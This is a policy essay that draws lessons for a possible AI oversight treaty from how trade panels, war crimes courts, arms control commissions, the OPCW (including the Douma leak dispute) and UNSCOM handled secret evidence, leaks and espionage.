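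For decades the United States and some others held that these words leave the whole decision to the state invoking them. A panel first rejected that view in 2019, in a case where Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Central Asia. The panel ruled that judges can decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. The state may then define its own security interests, as long as it does so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausible as a way of protecting them. Russia won on that test. It had been reluctant to describe the emergency in detail, but the panel could establish from public sources, including UN General Assembly resolutions, that the two countries had been in a grave conflict since 2014.

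In December 2022, panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium, but this time they ruled against the state invoking security. The United States replied that the WTO had no right to second-guess its security decisions, and appealed.

These rulings concern actions. Panels have rarely had to interpret the clause on information, which has no list of circumstances for a judge to check. In a footnote, the panel in the Canadian case accepted that a government might consider itself justified in withholding something for national security, but said it would expect a clear explanation of why the information needed protection. Canada had given none for its cabinet papers. An AI treaty that copied the trade clause would let any member keep silent about any military data centre. Its drafters could still specify whether judges may count that silence against the member, which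 the trade treaty leaves open.

### Appeals with nobody to hear them

The WTO's Appellate Body has no members, so no one can now correct a panel that handles secret evidence badly. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, under presidents of both parties. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, dates the end of guaranteed two-stage dispute settlement to 11 December 2019 in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

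A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel's ruling does not bind the losing government while an appeal is pending, so a government can now avoid a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose seven seats are all vacant. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured domestic products, and the United States appealed. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, describes the ruling as stuck in a legal void. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States appealed just as it was blocking, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 countries to fill the seats. It has since blocked the proposal for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

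Some WTO members have agreed to take appeals to arbitrators instead, under an April 2020 arrangement (Third World Network). The United States has not joined. Governments still bring cases, and in November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on new American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). None of this trouble arose from secrecy. The procedures for protecting evidence are still sound, but the most powerful member can ignore the result. An AI body with excellent reading rooms for confidential evidence could end up in the same position.

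### War crimes courts and the promise not to tell

A trade panel lets the accused government's representatives read everything the panel reads, which intelligence services will rarely accept. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia depended on intelligence services' evidence, so it had to offer them better terms. Carnegie and Carson write that the tribunal won governments over by holding closed hearings more often and using intelligence as leads.

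The second of these rests on Rule 70 of the tribunal's rules of procedure. A government could give the prosecutor information in confidence, solely to help find new evidence, and the prosecutor could not reveal the information or its origin without that government's consent. Investigators could use it much as nuclear inspectors use a tip. If a satellite picture showed freshly disturbed earth near a Bosnian village, they could dig there, and the defence would examine the bodies and bullets in court instead of the picture.

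When the prosecutor wanted to use the secret itself as evidence, the government had to agree, and the accused had to see the material before the prosecutor used it at trial. Even then, the judges could not order that government to produce anything further, and a witness the prosecutor called to present the material could decline to answer questions about it on grounds of confidentiality. The judges could still exclude the evidence if using it would make the trial unfair.

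In the trial of Slobodan Milošević, Wesley Clark, the American general who had commanded NATO's forces during the Kosovo war, testified for the prosecution under Rule 70 in December 2003. The United States insisted on a closed public gallery, on having its own representatives in the courtroom, and on a delay before the transcript was released so that it could ask for deletions. Milošević, who was conducting his own defence, could hear the evidence and challenge it, but only within limits on questioning that the United States had helped to set.

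### What the defence never sees

A prosecutor who collects thousands of confidential documents as leads may find some that help the accused. Prosecutors normally have to give such documents to the defence, but this prosecutor has promised to keep them secret, and the defence can't object that a document is being withheld if it doesn't know the document exists.

The case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general tried at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, suggests how much can depend on access to secret evidence. In 1997 the prosecutor asked Croatia for military documents about him, and Croatia refused on grounds of national security. The tribunal's appeal judges held that invoking security was not enough to settle the matter, and proposed that a judge examine disputed documents in private. But they could not seize the documents and could only report Croatia to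 the UN Security Council. In March 2000 the trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in prison. By then, a new Croatian government had begun to open the archives. In 2004, with much more evidence available, the appeal judges overturned most of the convictions and cut the sentence to nine years.

An adverse inference would not have helped Blaškić. Inferences work in trade disputes because the government that hides the evidence is also the one that loses the case, but here the party that hid the evidence was not the one who went to prison. An AI body that investigated companies would face the same problem whenever a developer's best defence was in files its own government had classified.

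The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, inherited the tribunal's methods. Carnegie and Carson quote a description of the tribunal as a "laboratory" for using secret evidence in such trials, and note its influence on the court's design. The court's founding treaty lets the prosecutor accept confidential leads, and the court's first trial nearly collapsed as a result. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, was accused of using child soldiers. The prosecutor held more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence, most of them from the United Nations, and had promised not to disclose them. The providers would not let even the judges read them. In June 2008 the judges stopped the proceedings because a fair trial had become impossible. The providers then let the judges examine the documents, and the trial opened in January 2009. The court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

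After that episode, the prosecutor can still promise a government that its tip will stay out of the courtroom. But the appeal judges held that the court must be able to see the material, so that someone other than the prosecutor can decide whether the accused needs it.

Under Article 72 of the treaty, a state that objects to the disclosure of its own security secrets must first try to reach a solution with the judges and the two sides. They can narrow the request, look for the same fact in another source, or agree on a summary, on deletions or on a closed hearing. If this fails and the judges consider the evidence necessary to decide guilt or innocence, their powers depend on who holds it. If the court has to ask a state for the evidence, it cannot force the state to hand it over. If that state is a member and is breaking its obligations, the court can report it to the other members, or to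 the Security Council if the Council referred the case. The judges can also draw whatever inference seems appropriate about the disputed fact. If the evidence is already within the court's reach, they can order its disclosure. The treaty doesn't specify whom an inference should favour, but fairness would usually require it to favour the accused.

### Commissions that met behind closed doors

Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have let foreign judges rule on its missile forces, so their 1972 treaty on missile defences set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from the two countries met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no chairman to break ties and could not issue rulings. Its regulations kept the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them.

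Much of what is known about the commission's early work comes from an account that US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to the Senate in February 1978. In 1973 American satellites had spotted Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design that might have been extra missile launchers. The Soviet side explained in the commission that they were underground command posts, and further observation supported this. The Soviet side complained in turn that satellites could not see through the large shelters the Americans put over their own silos during building work, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted that it was late in dismantling some old launchers, and it caught up within months. It also complained in the commission about leaks of the proceedings to the American press.

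None of these cases needed a verdict. Each side could check the other by satellite, so both could later see whether an explanation given in private was true. Neither had to reveal its best pictures, because the accused knew what it had built. A government that had broken a rule could correct the breach without confessing publicly. When a breach is ambiguous or minor, settling it privately in this way may be the quickest remedy yet devised.

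The method worked badly once the two governments stopped wanting it to work. In 1983 the Americans discovered a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials maintained in the commission that it was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan's administration publicly declared it a violation in January 1984, and the commission made no progress for years. The facts had hardly changed by 1989, but the Soviet Union had new leaders, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar broke the treaty.

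The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles had a similar commission, and its last big dispute depended on secret evidence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, but for years it would not publicly identify the missile, to protect its sources. Russia said it could not tell which missile the Americans meant, and made accusations of its own. The commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years but settled nothing. The Americans named the missile in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that it existed but insisted its range was legal, and in January 2019 displayed its launch canister. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

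The commission under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, did not last much longer. Russia called off a commission meeting in Cairo in November 2022, shortly before it was due to begin. Three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Fairness, secrecy, speed and belief

| | Trade panel | War crimes court | Closed commission |
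|---|---|---|---|
| What the accused can see | All the evidence, through approved readers | The evidence used at trial, but not the leads behind it | Whatever the accuser decides to show |
| Who controls a secret | The panel, once a party has submitted it | Largely the government that supplied it | The government that holds it |
| Time to a result | One year to many | Usually several years | Months, or no result |
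| What the public gets | A reasoned ruling with figures missing | Mostly open hearings and a reasoned judgment | Nothing, unless both sides agree |

The Canadian case took 13 months from the creation of the panel to the adoption of the rulings, going by the date in the WTO's *Canada* (2017), but it ran on a special fast timetable. In the Airbus case, the two sides first held talks in November 2004, according to the WTO's *Report of the Panel*, and the WTO (2019) was still issuing a report on compliance 15 years later. Milošević died in 2006, four years into his trial, without a verdict. An AI developer may replace a model within a year, so a body that took this long could be ruling on systems no longer in use. It would therefore need some power to order a pause while it worked.

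Neither the trade panels nor the courts will decide against the accused on a document that the accused's own representatives have never seen. The nuclear agency has been less strict, since Iran had to answer for documents when it had seen only some of them. That may be defensible, because the agency's Board decides whether a state has earned its neighbours' confidence and does not send anyone to prison. But it helps explain why Iran could dispute the agency's case for so long and still find governments willing to listen.

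Suppose one state accuses another of running a forbidden training run at a hidden site, and its evidence is an intercepted message. Under the trade rules, officials of the accused state would read the message, and the accuser would lose its source. The tribunal's method would protect the source, but only if inspectors could use the message to find other evidence they could show openly, before the site's operators deleted it. In a closed commission, the accuser could hint at what it knows and ask for an explanation, which might be enough to stop the run. But if the accused state denied everything, the commission would have no way to decide who was right, and the treaty's other members might never learn of the dispute.

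## Who judges an accusation that the body itself leaked?

When a government accuses inspectors of leaking its secrets, the inspectorate is the accused and also holds most of the evidence, whereas trade panels and war crimes judges rule on the conduct of others. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Director-General investigates first, and a separate commission can take up the case if the government rejects the result. The procedure's hardest public test came from two of the OPCW's own former inspectors, who disputed its finding on a chemical attack in Syria.

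### From a complaint to a penalty

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality defines a breach broadly, as any unauthorised disclosure of the organisation's information to any person, government or company, whatever the intention and whether or not it does harm. A second offence, violating the duty to protect information, doesn't require a disclosure. An inspector who leaves a file on a train could commit it even if the file is returned unopened.

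A case then goes through these steps:

1. A government complains in writing. If it can, it states what information escaped, when and where, and what damage it expects. The Director-General must then investigate, and must also do so without a complaint if the known facts give good reason to suspect a violation.
2. The Director-General tells the governments and staff involved, and reviews the evidence. If it would not show a violation even if it were true, the case can end there. If there is a case to answer and a state's interests are at stake, the Executive Council learns that an investigation is under way.
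3. While the investigation continues, the Director-General can cut off a suspect's access to information, stop their pay or suspend them. The suspect receives the reasons by registered letter.
4. Investigators collect documents and interview staff in confidence. If they have not finished after three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to those who will receive the final one, except the suspects.
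5. The Director-General writes two reports. The full one goes to those directly involved, including the suspect and the government that complained. Any other member can ask for a version without the secrets and private details.
6. The Director-General disciplines serving staff under the staff rules, and they can appeal. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or a cut in financial entitlements such as those from its provident fund.
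7. If a serious breach has caused damage, the Director-General may also waive the culprit's immunity so that a national court can try them.

The last step works only if the suspect is in a country with a suitable law. If the suspect lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can only ask the members for authority to talk to that country. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015), a law article on the OPCW's immunities, reports almost no legal conflicts over them, so courts have probably had few chances to test this route.

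Under the OPCW's breach procedure, the Director-General must personally direct the investigation, although a senior member of staff may do the work. This is sensible when the suspect is a junior official, but much less so when the suspect is the Director-General. Iran accuses the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency of leaking. If a government made the same charge against the OPCW's Director-General, the procedure names nobody else to direct the investigation.

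### Who pays for a stolen secret?

One argument for the treaty's rule that the OPCW is not liable for its staff's confidentiality breaches is that members fund the organisation, so a large award would fall mostly on governments that had done nothing wrong. But the rule leaves the owner of the secret to seek compensation from someone else.

Suppose a former inspector sells a manufacturing process and the company that developed it loses 50 million euros. Once the inspector has lost immunity, the company could sue, but few inspectors could pay that much. It could also sue the competitor that bought the process, if it can identify the buyer and the courts in the buyer's country are willing to help. Otherwise it depends on its own government. The Policy on Confidentiality deliberately leaves compensation to national law or to special agreements between the OPCW and particular members. In the United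 States, the 1998 law implementing the treaty lets an injured firm sue the federal government for wrongs that the OPCW's inspectors commit. A company in a country without such a law may have to bear the whole loss.

### Twenty people without a case

A government dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can go to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. According to OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997), it has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. Governments nominate them for their experience in fields such as arbitration, the chemical industry or data security. They may hold no other office in the organisation and take no instructions from the secretariat.

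The Commission can consider a breach involving both a state and the organisation, a dispute between two states that both choose it, or any other confidentiality dispute that the OPCW's members refer to it. A government, or the Director-General on the organisation's behalf, starts a case about the organisation by filing a claim with the registry, which receives the papers and keeps the records. The members gave that job, subject to an agreement on protecting secrets, to the International Bureau of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, so the accused organisation would not control the case file.

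The other side has 30 days to reply. The Commission's chair must offer mediation within 21 days of the reply, and the mediator must meet the two sides within 15 days after they accept a mediation plan. More than two months can therefore pass before they meet. If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts. If both sides consent, a panel of five members can instead propose terms of settlement (conciliation) or make a binding decision (arbitration). Each side may nominate one of the five.

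If nobody agrees to arbitration, the Commission can only report whether there was a breach, who was responsible, how much damage it caused and what the remedy should be. Neither side has to accept its recommendations. It has stronger powers to find facts. It can require documents from either side, order measures to preserve evidence, and make the Director-General investigate again. Its report must contain nothing confidential, so it puts any necessary secrets in a classified annex. It can also appoint outside experts, but a party can reject any expert who would have to read its secrets.

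No public record shows that the Commission has ever heard a real dispute. Its members meet every year and practise on invented cases, and in 1997 the OPCW's members agreed to pay for up to three days of training a year in settling disputes. Perhaps the staff have leaked very little that hurt a state, but the Commission also has little to offer a government that has suffered a leak. The government would have to describe its secret to more people and wait months, and it could win only a recommendation unless the other side agreed to arbitration. Companies and inspectors can't file claims, so neither of the inspectors in the Syrian case could have taken his dispute to the Commission.

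### What leaked about Douma

On 7 April 2018, more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not to identify who had.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist who spent more than 16 years at the OPCW, was the main author of the mission's first draft report, which was over 100 pages long and left several important questions open. In July 2018 the OPCW published a 34-page interim report and kept the rest for further analysis. Whelan's contract ended later that year. The final report, published on 1 March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

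An internal assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media on or about 13 May 2019, according to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Ian Henderson, another inspector, had written it and thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. His superiors had told him that this concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the mission's mandate, and to give the assessment to a new team set up to identify attackers.

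Fernando Arias, then Director-General, opened an investigation in July, and more documents came out while it was under way. In October Whelan, under the name "Alex", put his case to an invited panel in Brussels, and from late November WikiLeaks published ten documents.

Much of the published detail comes from people who took a side. A critic of the two inspectors wrote al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), as well as an e-book against people who deny that the Syrian attacks happened. The al-bab article reports that the investigators interviewed 29 people. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan replied with questions and demands about the procedure. In February 2020, after about seven months, the investigators accused both men of "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", but they did not find enough evidence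 that Whelan had leaked Henderson's assessment. The article adds that on 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the assessment appeared online, Russia had sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders.

The OPCW censured both men and barred Whelan from working for it again. The inspectors could have broken the rules and still have been punished unlawfully, and neither fact would show whether the OPCW was right about the chlorine. Campaigners have since argued about the case as though one answer would settle all three questions.

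### Did the inspectors break the rules?

Whelan probably did breach confidentiality, at least in Brussels. The OPCW classified information about the Douma investigation as Highly Protected, its most secret grade. If Whelan showed unpublished material to outsiders, as al-bab describes, he gave it to people with no official need to know. In an article for The Grayzone, a news site that has campaigned on the inspectors' behalf, Whelan calls the accusations spurious. He says he wanted to expose bias in the investigation, but the OPCW's definition of a breach has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

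Another accusation against Whelan is much weaker. Maté (2026), in *‘Highly Protected’*, also writing for The Grayzone, reports that the OPCW objected to two letters Whelan sent to Arias in March and April 2019, which contained detailed, Highly Protected information from toxicologists. Sending such a letter could break the handling rules, for instance if it went by ordinary post, but Arias was the official with primary responsibility for protecting that information. Rules this broad can make it an offence to tell the head of the organisation, in useful detail, what is wrong with its report.

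Henderson's side of the story has reached the public mainly through sympathisers. *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers*, another Grayzone article, reposted by the Ron Paul Institute, cites his written testimony to the United Nations and argues that it contradicts his former managers' description of him. None of these accounts establishes who gave his assessment to the website.

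### Was the punishment lawful?

International organisations are generally immune from national employment courts. Whelan therefore took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency in Geneva. The tribunal hears staff disputes for the OPCW and many other bodies, and it ruled in his favour in Judgment No. 5122. Al-bab dates the judgment to about November 2025, but hardly anybody noticed it until Maté published Whelan's article about it on 30 April 2026.

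Commentators who disagree about almost everything else give compatible accounts of the ruling. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a post that takes Whelan's side, gives the fullest list of the tribunal's orders. According to the post, the tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process before punishing him. The tribunal therefore set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 disciplinary decisions against him and ordered the organisation to pay him 20,000 euros in moral damages and 2,000 euros in costs. Al-bab also reports a due process finding and the same damages, and notes that Whelan had originally asked for 350,000 euros. It says the tribunal also appears to have told the OPCW to withdraw its investigation report, but that the report was still on the organisation's website in May 2026.

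The punishment was therefore unlawful, but the judgment does not clear Whelan of breaking the rules. Once judges find that an employer never properly put the charges to an employee, they do not need to decide whether the charges were true.

The OPCW's policy made such a mistake easier. It calls for due process and requires the Director-General to notify staff when an investigation into them begins. But the passage on penalties for former staff doesn't mention a written charge or a chance to reply, and it lets the Director-General act without consulting the disciplinary committee. The OPCW could easily have sent a letter listing the charges and allowed a month to answer them.

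Arias also had too many roles. He ordered the investigation, imposed the penalty and led the organisation whose report the two men had attacked. When he presented the results to member governments, he said that the inspectors "are not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were wrong. He may have judged the evidence honestly, but nobody outside the organisation corrected the procedure for more than five years.

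The tribunal offers dissenters only limited protection. On 6 February 2025 it dismissed the claims of Francesco Zambon, who said he had suffered retaliation at the World Health Organization after trying to report inappropriate conduct. Six campaign groups expressed "deep concern and disappointment" in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. Zambon's case and Whelan's are too different to show a pattern. But Whelan won because of how the OPCW had punished him, so another employee with an equally serious scientific objection could lose if the employer followed the correct procedure.

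### Was the chemical finding right?

By Almassian's own account, the tribunal did not rule on the evidence from Douma. The dissenters' best argument concerns how the victims died. In June 2018 members of the mission, including Whelan, consulted German military toxicologists. Maté writes that they thought the victims' rapid collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth were inconsistent with chlorine poisoning, and that they raised the possibility of a staged attack. A nerve agent might have explained the foaming, but the OPCW's tests had found none. Whelan adds that the levels of certain chlorinated chemicals at the scene were no higher than one would expect in nature. If neither chlorine nor a nerve agent killed these people, somebody might have arranged the bodies.

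Maté says the OPCW has now admitted burying this evidence. In the sentence he quotes from its submission to the tribunal, the OPCW says only that detailed information from toxicology experts "was not included in the Final Report". This confirms an omission, which is serious if the advice was as Whelan describes it, but doesn't establish what the experts concluded or why the OPCW left it out.

In January 2023 the OPCW team responsible for identifying attackers reported that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. It had consulted a different toxicologist, who considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert looked only at selected witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. Al-bab responds to the wider charge of suppression by saying that the 2019 report dealt with most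 of the material from Whelan's draft. It also points out that the draft mentioned a "non chemical-related incident" as only one of several possibilities. Whelan says his first letters did not dispute whether a chemical attack had taken place.

The OPCW's finding is still the better supported. Two teams with different tasks reached it nearly four years apart, and the dissenters have given reasons to doubt it but no comparable evidence that anyone staged the deaths. However, both teams belonged to the same secretariat, and outsiders can't judge the decision to omit the German advice unless the OPCW discloses its reasons.

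More evidence may emerge, as Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW 37 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents since the old government fell in December 2024. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the old government's undeclared chemical arsenal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs make that government's past denials less believable in general, but they don't settle what happened in Douma.

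### Where a scientist could take an objection

Whelan says he tried to raise his concerns inside the organisation first. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and received no reply. In April he asked a senior director to help him get a meeting, and offered to fly to the Netherlands. The Director-General's chief of cabinet wanted another letter before he would consider a meeting. Whelan saw a conflict of interest because, by his account, this official had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria over Douma. Arias answered on 7 June, after Henderson's assessment had leaked. According to Whelan, Arias addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

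In August Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had been with him in Germany to ask for their help. The chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were to "not engage with this person". Whelan learned of this only because the OPCW gave the correspondence to the tribunal as part of its defence.

The organisation presented the same events differently. It told the tribunal that Whelan had come to the mission's offices every day in July 2018 to demand documents, whereas he says he asked once. Arias told member governments that the two inspectors had "manifestly incomplete information" about the investigation and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. This could be true, but it would not justify the silence, because a scientist who missed the last six months of an investigation may well be wrong about its conclusion and still have noticed an omission that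 deserves an explanation.

The OPCW could have provided that explanation without publishing its secrets. It already writes leak reports in full and redacted versions, and it could do the same for scientific disagreements. An inspector who disagreed with a draft would write a classified dissent before publication. Two or three outside scientists, cleared in advance to read Highly Protected material, would examine the dissent and the evidence and reply in writing. The published report would state what the disagreement was about and how the reviewers had resolved it. In the Douma report, one paragraph might have been enough to say that some toxicologists doubted chlorine had caused the deaths, and to explain why the mission still believed someone had used chlorine. The names of the witnesses and experts would have stayed secret.

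The rules would have to count a disclosure to the reviewers as authorised, or an inspector could commit a breach by using the channel. Somebody other than the Director-General should choose the reviewers. The reviewers would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that one objector couldn't delay a report indefinitely. People who have recently left should also be able to use the channel, since Whelan left about six months before the final report came out.

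A government under investigation could abuse a dissent channel by pressing its nationals on the staff to object. Published dissents would also be easy to quote out of context, and Russia, which had claimed since 2013 that Syrian rebels faked attacks, could have used them that way. But the leaks gave Russia the same objections and did more damage, because they made the OPCW look as if it had something to hide. A published dissent would at least come with an answer. Letting three more people read the confidential material would slightly increase the risk of a leak, though probably by less than leaving a determined scientist with nobody to talk to.

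Inspectors at an AI oversight body would probably disagree more often than chemists do, because methods for testing AI models are newer and less settled. Suppose an inspector suspected that a developer had fabricated its training logs, and the body's leaders were about to declare the developer compliant. Reviewers might have to read the logs at the developer's site, and they would need to finish before the leaders announced the result.

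If the inspector then went public, the leaders whose judgement he had questioned should not decide his punishment. The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission is suited to such cases because its members have signed secrecy agreements and work independently of the secretariat. The OPCW's member states would only have to change the rules so that an inspector could bring a case.

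## Where has the protection of secrets failed, and what did it cost?

The quarrel over Douma damaged the reputation of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but its inspectors kept working. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, lost their access in 1998, after American intelligence had used their work for its own purposes, and the Security Council abolished their organisation a year later. A planned inspectorate for biological weapons never opened, and its opponents in the United States said that it would have exposed the secrets of drug companies and the armed forces. Secrecy may explain less of such failures than it seems to, because a government that dislikes inspection for some other reason can always say that it has something to protect.

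### Inspectors on loan

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and its longer-range missiles. It left the nuclear work to the nuclear agency and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. UNSCOM could inspect any place at any time, but it had no budget. Most people expected it to finish in about a year, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, so it borrowed what it needed. (UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, was its successor.)

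Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman, told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that governments provided and paid its professional staff, including him. Governments also supplied equipment. France sent protective suits, Britain sent computers, Germany sent helicopters, and the United States lent a U-2 spy plane, repainted in UN colours. The UN paid the secretaries and gave each visiting inspector about $100 a day for local costs such as hotels.

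UNSCOM got its first team to Iraq within two months by borrowing staff from governments, and many countries lent their best people. Borrowing was also hard to avoid, because very few people have made chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and a handful of governments employ nearly all of them. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy head, said in Crossette's *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (1999), "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts." But UNSCOM had no way to vet the people it received. In its early days someone, apparently a Russian, warned Iraq of coming inspections, until UNSCOM found the leaks and changed its procedures.

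UNSCOM also borrowed the encryption for some of its messages between Baghdad and New York. UNMOVIC explains that the inspectors badly wanted to keep their plans from Iraq but thought it less essential to keep them from the countries with the best code-breakers. The United States, UNSCOM's most important supporter, was one of those countries.

UNSCOM would not have needed much money to pay for its own staff and equipment. When Iraq began selling oil under UN control in 1996, UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds. On sales of 2 billion dollars every six months, this came to 16 million dollars, roughly its cash costs. This excludes the salaries and machines that governments were still providing, but even several times as much would have been a modest sum for the Security Council to find in 1991.

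### How the listening changed hands

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, which exposed how much Iraq had hidden. UNSCOM worked out that the units moving documents and equipment away from its inspectors also guarded Saddam, and that they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened to those frequencies to find weapons would also learn how Saddam was protected.

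Scott Ritter, an inspector and former American marine, suggested that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners, and Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, agreed. US officials later described the operation to the Washington Post, in an article that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* In 1996 and 1997 inspectors recorded Iraqi messages, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic equipment that relayed the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, its code-breaking service, and let only Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, see the results.

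UNSCOM had begun to lose control of the results well before that. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the head of the CIA that his inspectors had carried out three of these missions and been "denied access to the data collected by these missions", according to a memo quoted in Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*. After the takeover UNSCOM could not tell what it was missing, because the Americans supplied partial transcripts, whereas Israel's code-breakers had supplied full ones. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to inspect the raw material.

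American officials said they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons, and that anything else they learned was a bonus. They also said the material they kept had been of little value in their campaign against the Iraqi government, which suggests that someone had tried to use it. Ritter resigned in August 1998. "They bullied their way in and took it over," he told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*. Butler said it was completely false that he had handed the Americans such an operation.

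In March 1999 the Washington Post reported another operation, which, unlike the scanners, had not begun as an UNSCOM project. In 1996 American technicians installed a relay to send pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and hid antennas inside it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that this spying took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and was designed to gather information unrelated to banned weapons. Ekeus and Butler both said they had not known about it. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told. Ekeus later accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections for their own ends, including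 to follow Saddam's movements, as The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reports.

UNSCOM had a rule against this. Ekeus said that inspectors signed a promise never to reveal what they found to their own governments. But an inspector's promise does little to restrain a government that owns the equipment, employs the technicians and does the decoding. Nobody at the UN could check, either. The United States had a veto on the Security Council, and Kofi Annan's spokesman pointed out in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) that supervising UNSCOM was the Council's job and that nobody on Annan's staff could see classified American intelligence.

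AI inspectors would be tempted to borrow in the same way, because the people who know how to train a frontier model work for a few companies in a few countries. Any monitoring device in a data centre would also contain chips made by some country's industry. A Chinese official asked to admit an American-built device could reasonably fear a repeat of the camera relay.

### Did the spying end the inspections?

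The press reports cannot have caused Iraq's decision to stop cooperating, because the detailed stories about eavesdropping only began to appear on 6 January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing. A more obvious motive was the trade sanctions, which had lasted eight years. Iraq had stopped expecting inspectors to help lift them, and after the bombing it refused even to discuss monitoring until the sanctions ended.

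Iraq's leaders, however, were already suspicious before the newspaper reports. They had complained about spying for years and had expelled American inspectors for a time. The 2003 invasion revealed that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons left to protect, so a good explanation for its obstruction in the late 1990s is that Saddam was protecting himself. From 1996 the inspectors were investigating the organisations that guarded him. "We knew a hell of a lot of information about presidential security," Ritter told Lynch, although he said his team threw away anything that bore on Saddam's personal safety. The December bombs hit the headquarters of those organisations and the home of the man in charge of both hiding weapons and protecting Saddam. Lynch found it unclear whether the eavesdropping had guided the bombers, but Saddam was unlikely to wait for proof before suspecting that it had.

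If this is right, better rules would have helped only up to a point. The inspectors' knowledge was dangerous to Saddam even when they used it honestly, because the people who guarded him also handled the concealment. But a commission that did its own decoding and shared nothing might have persuaded some of his officials that it was after only the weapons, which was impossible for one that sent its tapes to Israel and the United States.

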